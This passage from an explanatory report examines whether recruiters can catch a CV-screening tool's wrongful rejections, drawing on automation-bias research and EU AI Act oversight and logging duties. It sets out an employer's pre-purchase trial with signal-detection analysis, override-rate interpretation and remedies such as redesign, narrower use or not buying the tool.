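**Judging first** means that the reviewer records an opinion before seeing the recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar designs on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations but did not remove it, and participants liked the most effective ones least. Reviewers can still give up a correct opinion, as experts did with 38 initial estimates in the tissue experiment. For the CV tool, judging first also means reading all 15,000 rejected CVs properly, which takes 1,000 hours a year.

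Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment, suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that systems show the probability of each output. In the 2024 analysis, however, displaying the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Displaying confidence also cannot help with errors that the system makes with high confidence. For example, a tool that has lost half of an applicant's work history may assign high confidence to the conclusion that the applicant lacks experience.

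Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and the average gain in those three (g = 0.22) could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided some of the work, though this too is only an association.

Breast screening offers stronger evidence. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, an AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two readers, and required 44% fewer readings. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support leaving low-risk cases unread. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* adds that radiologists may unconsciously change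 how readily they call an image suspicious when sorting gives them a list with more cancers than usual.

If the CV tool sent recruiters only its 3,000 most doubtful rejections, they could spend 20 minutes on each in the same 1,000 hours. But if only 500 of the 800 mistakes were among those 3,000, even perfect reviewers would leave 300 suitable applicants rejected. Before accepting such a design, the employer needs to know how many errors fall outside the group sent for review.

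Dratsch recommended teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. According to Green, training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, even with explicit instructions to verify the output.

### Green's argument and the replies

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others require that officials have discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect, so the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame for errors from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.

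Green's example of blame is a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Something similar could happen to the employer's recruiters. The provider can advertise the tool's accuracy and, when a good applicant complains, point to the clause that makes the customer responsible for the final decision. It would be hard to establish whether the recruiter was at fault. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the right outcome is often uncertain in cases such as fair hiring, and that for now only expert testimony could prove automation bias.

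Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. If an agency trusts an algorithm only when people often correct it, Green advises the agency to improve the algorithm or stop using it.

One reply to Green's criticism is that oversight rules usually come with other requirements. Under the AI Act, a hiring tool with a human reviewer is still high-risk, and its provider must still meet the requirements on data, testing and risk. The criticism applies better to Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not cover a decision if a reviewer is sufficiently involved in it. It also applies to a risk file that relies on recruiters to make an otherwise unacceptable error rate acceptable.

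A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that human reviewers did preserve accountability in older systems, which flagged risks or ranked options while officials visibly made the decisions. This argument weakens as software takes over more of the steps before the decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that keeping a person in the loop is nevertheless becoming the default safeguard in American policy.

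Reviewers may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter for an explanation, and a recruiter can stop a system that has plainly gone wrong. These benefits do not justify the 90% in the provider's file, which is a claim about accuracy.

Green concedes that better design could improve oversight, but says it is an open question by how much. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would make it easier to defend systems that are unjust for other reasons, such as those that expand surveillance. This is a strong objection to police facial recognition, which many people would oppose even if it never made a mistake. It is weaker against a CV tool, because the main complaint there is that the tool rejects the wrong people, and a reviewer who prevented this would mostly resolve it.

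## Testing human oversight before purchase

The published experiments used other reviewers and other systems, so the employer still does not know how many of the CV tool's mistakes its own recruiters would catch, but it can find out before it signs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of testing oversight. With a checklist, an assessor confirms that, for example, the system has a stop button and the reviewers have had training. In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system while somebody counts how many bad outputs they detect and correctly override. A checklist takes less time and skill, but a product can pass it even if its reviewers catch nothing. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two. A buyer may as well start with the checklist, because a tool that fails it doesn't need an empirical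 test.

### An hour with the interface

The employer should ask for a working copy of the version on offer, load its own CVs into it and have a recruiter use it for an hour while a colleague takes notes. A salesperson's demonstration is a poor substitute because the salesperson already knows where everything is.

| Question | How to check | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| What does the reviewer see besides the score? | Open a two-column CV that the tool has misread | A percentage and a summary, with the original CV behind a link |
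| How many steps does an override take? | Count the clicks for ten approvals and ten overrides | One click to approve and nine to override, or a button that approves a whole page |
| Does the tool record reasons? | Approve one rejection, override another, and look both up the next day | Only overrides need a reason, and "the tool misread the CV" is not among the choices |
| What does the stop control halt? | Press it halfway through a batch | New recommendations stop, but refusal letters still go out |
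| What do the logs keep? | Ask for the log of this session | The final decision, without the tool's recommendation or the reviewer's name |

A slow override form can push reviewers towards approval, though the provider may consider the delay trivial. If the form takes 45 seconds, 800 overrides a year take only ten hours, but a recruiter with three minutes per CV will notice losing a quarter of the next applicant's time with each override. Smaller details can have the same effect. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mentions even the colours in which a system displays its decision.

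To test the stop control, the employer can load 200 applications, press the button after about 50 and check where each application ends up. The processed and waiting applications should add up to 200, and no letters should go out after the stop. Someone then has to deal with the roughly 150 still waiting, which takes about ten hours at four minutes each. The human oversight guide from AESIA (2025) therefore calls for a continuity plan as well as a way to switch the system off immediately.

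*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 14 into similar checks, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. Such a check shows that the override works, while the trial tests whether recruiters will know when to use it.

### What the logs keep

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the text that Eduverse reproduces, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match. The provider of a hiring tool could therefore argue that its logs may leave out the recruiters. AESIA recommends recording the action the system proposed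 and the person's final action. Without both, nobody can work out later how often the recruiters disagreed with the tool.

A draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, has been open for comment since 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists publication for the end of May 2027. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. For the CV tool, the most useful such event would be a recruiter not opening a CV before the refusal goes out. Where a harm is irreversible, the draft requires providers to plan for logs that last until somebody can identify and attribute the harm.

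Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short for hiring, where a wrongful rejection is often irreversible. However, data protection law does not let employers keep CVs indefinitely. One compromise is to delete the CV and keep the recommendation, the decision and the timings under a code. The employer could still follow trends but could no longer check whether a particular rejection was right.

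Timings also show how fast each recruiter works, so the employer and workers' representatives should agree on who may see them and for what purpose. Otherwise, recruiters may start leaving CVs open on the screen to look thorough.

### The workload sum

Reviewing 15,000 recommended rejections a year takes 750 hours at three minutes each, or three hours every working day. At ten seconds each, it takes about 42 hours, roughly one working week. A vendor could describe either in a sales presentation as "a recruiter reviews every rejection".

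The employer should compare these figures with the staff time it plans to assign. If two recruiters each have half an hour a day for reviews, that makes 250 hours a year, or one minute per rejection. The employer can triple the hours, or it can keep the one-minute review and test that. It should also ask the provider how long reviewers had for each CV when the 90% in the provider's risk management file was measured. If they had five minutes, the figure does not apply to a department that allows one.

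An annual average understates the workload in busy months. If a third of the rejections arrive in eight weeks, recruiters will have 125 to read each day, which takes more than six hours at three minutes each. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. An employer that follows this advice needs enough staff to do so in the busy weeks too.

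### A trial with 40 known mistakes

Suppose the employer pays for the three minutes. It runs the tool on last year's applications and draws 750 recommended rejections at random. Two people who know the jobs read all 750, mixed with some shortlisted CVs so that they cannot guess the recommendation, and agree on who was suitable. This takes each of them at least 50 hours. They find 40 suitable applicants among the 750, or 5.3%, the same share as the 800 suitable applicants among a year's 15,000 rejections.

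Five recruiters who would do the job after the purchase then review 150 rejections each, on the real interface and at the planned pace of 60 a day. They do not know which recommendations are wrong, or how many. The employer has written down that they must catch at least 35 of the 40 wrong recommendations, the 87.5% that the provider's limit requires.

The employer could use invented mistakes instead. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds in and the deployer switches on in a test environment, before going live and for training. In one of its examples, an insulin pump suggests an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice. Such a mode is worth asking for, but invented mistakes can be too easy to spot. Any recruiter would notice if the tool rejected an applicant who plainly meets every requirement. The tool's own mistakes, however,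 include rejecting applicants whose CVs look weak because half the text is missing. Making half the recommendations wrong would save reading time, but the employer should avoid it because people find errors more easily when errors are common.

The trial produces these results:

| | Recruiters overturned the rejection | Recruiters accepted it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 10 | 30 | 40 |
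| Correct rejections | 71 | 639 | 710 |
| Total | 81 | 669 | 750 |

The recruiters caught 25% of the mistakes and overturned 10% of the correct rejections. If they did the same all year, 600 of the 800 wrongful rejections would stand, compared with the 80 claimed in the provider's file. Those 600 are 3% of all applications, six times the provider's limit.

Because the sample has only 40 mistakes, the 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 14% to 40%. Between about 480 and 690 wrongful rejections would therefore remain, and even the lower figure is nearly five times the limit.

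A small trial can refute the provider's claim much more easily than confirm it. If the recruiters had caught 36 of the 40, the claimed 90%, the interval would run from 77% to 96%, and the employer could not rule out a breach of the limit. Only catching all 40 would put the whole interval above 87.5%. If the true rate is 90%, showing that it is above 87.5% would take about 550 known mistakes, or more than 10,000 rejections. No single employer will run a trial that large, but a provider with fifty customers might.

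A small test can be enough for a small employer that suspects the claim is wrong. If recruiters reviewed only 150 rejections and caught two of the eight mistakes among them, the confidence interval would be wide, from 7% to 59%, but still entirely below the required 87.5%.

### Poor eyesight or a high threshold

Recruiters can miss mistakes because they cannot tell them from correct rejections, or because they notice something odd and let it pass. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate these two causes. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence.

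Imagine that each rejection arouses some degree of doubt in the recruiter, who overturns it if the doubt passes a threshold. Wrong rejections arouse more doubt on average, but some correct ones look doubtful too. The usual measure of sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, assuming that both kinds of doubt follow bell curves of the same width:

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong rejections overturned}) - z(\text{share of correct rejections overturned})$$

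The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0.

1. For the 25% of wrong rejections, $z$ is −0.67.
2. For the 10% of correct rejections, $z$ is −1.28.
3. The difference, $d'$, is about 0.6.

A recruiter who overturned rejections at random would score 0. At 0.6, recruiters comparing a wrong rejection with a correct one would identify the wrong one about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing.

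If the employer told these recruiters to override more freely and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would have to overturn about 75% of the correct rejections to catch 90% of the mistakes. This would put more than 10,000 unsuitable applicants back on the shortlist every year. To catch more mistakes without overturning so many correct rejections, the recruiters need better information, more time or more knowledge of the jobs.

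Another team might also catch 10 of the 40 but overturn only 7 of the 710 correct rejections, giving a $d'$ of about 1.7. These recruiters see the mistakes fairly well but are reluctant to act, perhaps because somebody has criticised them for overrides. If they overrode as readily as the first team, they would catch about 65% of the mistakes. An employer that looked only at the catch rate would give both teams the same training.

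### Limits of the trial

Recruiters who know that somebody is checking their work read more carefully, and may go looking for mistakes. The trial therefore probably overstates how well they catch errors, so a bad result is more trustworthy than a good one. Two and a half days is also too short for habits to form. After six months of mostly correct recommendations, the same people may barely glance at the CV.

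The five recruiters may differ a great deal. One might have caught six of the eight mistakes in her pile and the others one each, which would also total ten. The Wilson interval ignores such differences and so understates the uncertainty about recruiters the employer hires later. The panel can also be wrong, and a few of the 71 "correct" rejections may have been good catches. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after an update or a change of staff.

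The employer can deal with habit by continuing to plant test cases after the purchase. Airports do this in X-ray screening. According to the EDPS, software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. AESIA wants forced errors kept out of live systems because they could cause real errors. The employer can satisfy both positions by planting fictitious applicants and never a false recommendation about a real one. If a recruiter misses a planted case, no real applicant loses a job, and the employer can withdraw the fictitious CVs before anyone arranges an interview.

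The trial covers only people who review one CV at a time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this real-time oversight and distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which somebody follows aggregate results over days or weeks and has the system corrected. The employer could test systemic oversight separately by giving the person responsible twelve weeks of totals, in which the rejection rate for shop applicants climbs from 75% to 90% after the fifth week, and recording the week in which they report a problem.

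### What override rates hide

Once the tool is in use, the employer will know how often recruiters overturn its rejections, but not how many of its mistakes they miss. Providers like to quote the override rate as evidence of human control, and critics quote low rates as evidence that there is none. The rate alone supports neither. For a year's 15,000 recommended rejections:

| Reviewers | Share of rejections overturned | Mistakes caught | Wrongful rejections left |
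|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 5.3% | 100% | 0 |
| The team in the trial | 10.8% | 25% | 600 |
| The reluctant team | 2.3% | 25% | 600 |
| Reviewers who override at random | 10.8% | 10.8% | 714 |

The team in the trial leaves as many suitable applicants rejected as the reluctant team does, even though it overrides more than four times as often. Its override rate, twice that of perfect reviewers, might look like independence.

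An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether officers exercised independent judgement. An auditor would have to know how often the system was wrong, and in which cases officers did not follow it, to choose between these readings.

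Changes in the rate are more informative. If it falls from 10% to 2% in six months and the provider has not changed the tool, the recruiters have probably stopped checking its decisions. If it falls in the week after an update, the tool may have improved. In either case, the employer should have a panel reread a random sample of the rejections that recruiters accepted, because the missed applicants are among them.

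### Duties of the employer and faults of the product

From December 2027, Article 26 gives the employer duties it must carry out itself, such as assigning competent people to oversight and monitoring the tool. In the wording Eduverse reproduces, those people must also have "the necessary support". The employer may organise its staff as it likes, but it must carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified, so an employer that allows one minute where the instructions require three is itself at fault.

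The employer must suspend use of a tool that may present a risk. The draft logging standard takes its definition of risk from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. If the employer had bought the tool before running the trial, it would know that about 600 wrongful rejections were getting through, while the provider's own file accepts 100. Even if the provider replied that only discriminatory mistakes count as harm, the employer would struggle to argue that it had no reason for concern.

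To find out who has to act, the employer should go through the 30 mistakes that the recruiters missed. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseers are and how well the available interventions work. Here the intervention worked, since the override function did what it should. The 30 cases might divide like this:

| Why the recruiters missed the mistake | Cases | Who can repair it |
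|---|---|---|
| The screen showed the text the tool had read, without the lines it had lost, and the original was behind a link | 18 | Provider |
| The recruiter did not recognise a vocational or foreign certificate | 9 | Employer, by training or reassigning staff |
| The recruiter spent less than ten seconds on the CV | 3 | Employer, by changing the workload or the targets |

The employer could tell recruiters to open every original document, but not all of them would. Only the provider can display the original beside the extracted text or fix the software that loses the lines. The employer also cannot fix a stop control that lets letters through or logs that omit the reviewer's decision. If the contract makes the employer responsible for "adequate human review", it would have to answer for faults it cannot fix, so it should have that clause changed before signing.

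### After a bad result

**Redesign** comes first if the product is the reason recruiters missed most of the mistakes. If the provider fixed the display and the recruiters then caught all 18 of those, they would catch 28 of the 40, or 70%, and 240 wrongful rejections a year would remain. That is a large improvement but still more than twice the limit, so the employer would also have to train its recruiters. It should then repeat the trial with 750 new rejections, because the recruiters may remember the old ones, and make payment depend on the result.

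**Narrower use** means keeping the tool away from applications it handles badly. Recruiters could read the 3,000 two-column CVs a year themselves, which would take about 200 hours at four minutes each. If those CVs accounted for the same 18 cases, about 240 wrongful rejections would again remain among the other applications, plus any mistakes the recruiters made on the 3,000. The employer could do this without the provider. It could also use the tool only to decide which CVs recruiters read first, and not to recommend rejections. The tool would then save almost no reading time, but strong candidates would hear back sooner.

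**More reviewers** help if the recruiters had too little time, which the employer can check by giving some of them six minutes per CV instead of three. Adding readers at the same pace does little for a team with a $d'$ of 0.6. If one objection were enough to overturn a rejection and readers erred independently, catching seven in eight wrong rejections would take eight readers per CV and 6,000 hours a year. Those readers would also overturn more than half of the correct rejections.

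The remaining option is **no purchase**. The provider will point out that the employer's present recruiters may be no better, and it may be right. If they find 80% of suitable applicants, as the recruiters in the provider's first test set did, they already turn away 800 suitable applicants a year. The employer can check this by having another group of its recruiters judge the same 750 CVs without the tool. If they pick out 32 of the 40 suitable applicants, the tool's recommendation was misleading the others, and the employer should reject the tool or insist on a design in which recruiters judge each CV before seeing the recommendation. If they pick out only 12, the tool did not cause the problem, and the employer should train its recruiters before it tests any product again.
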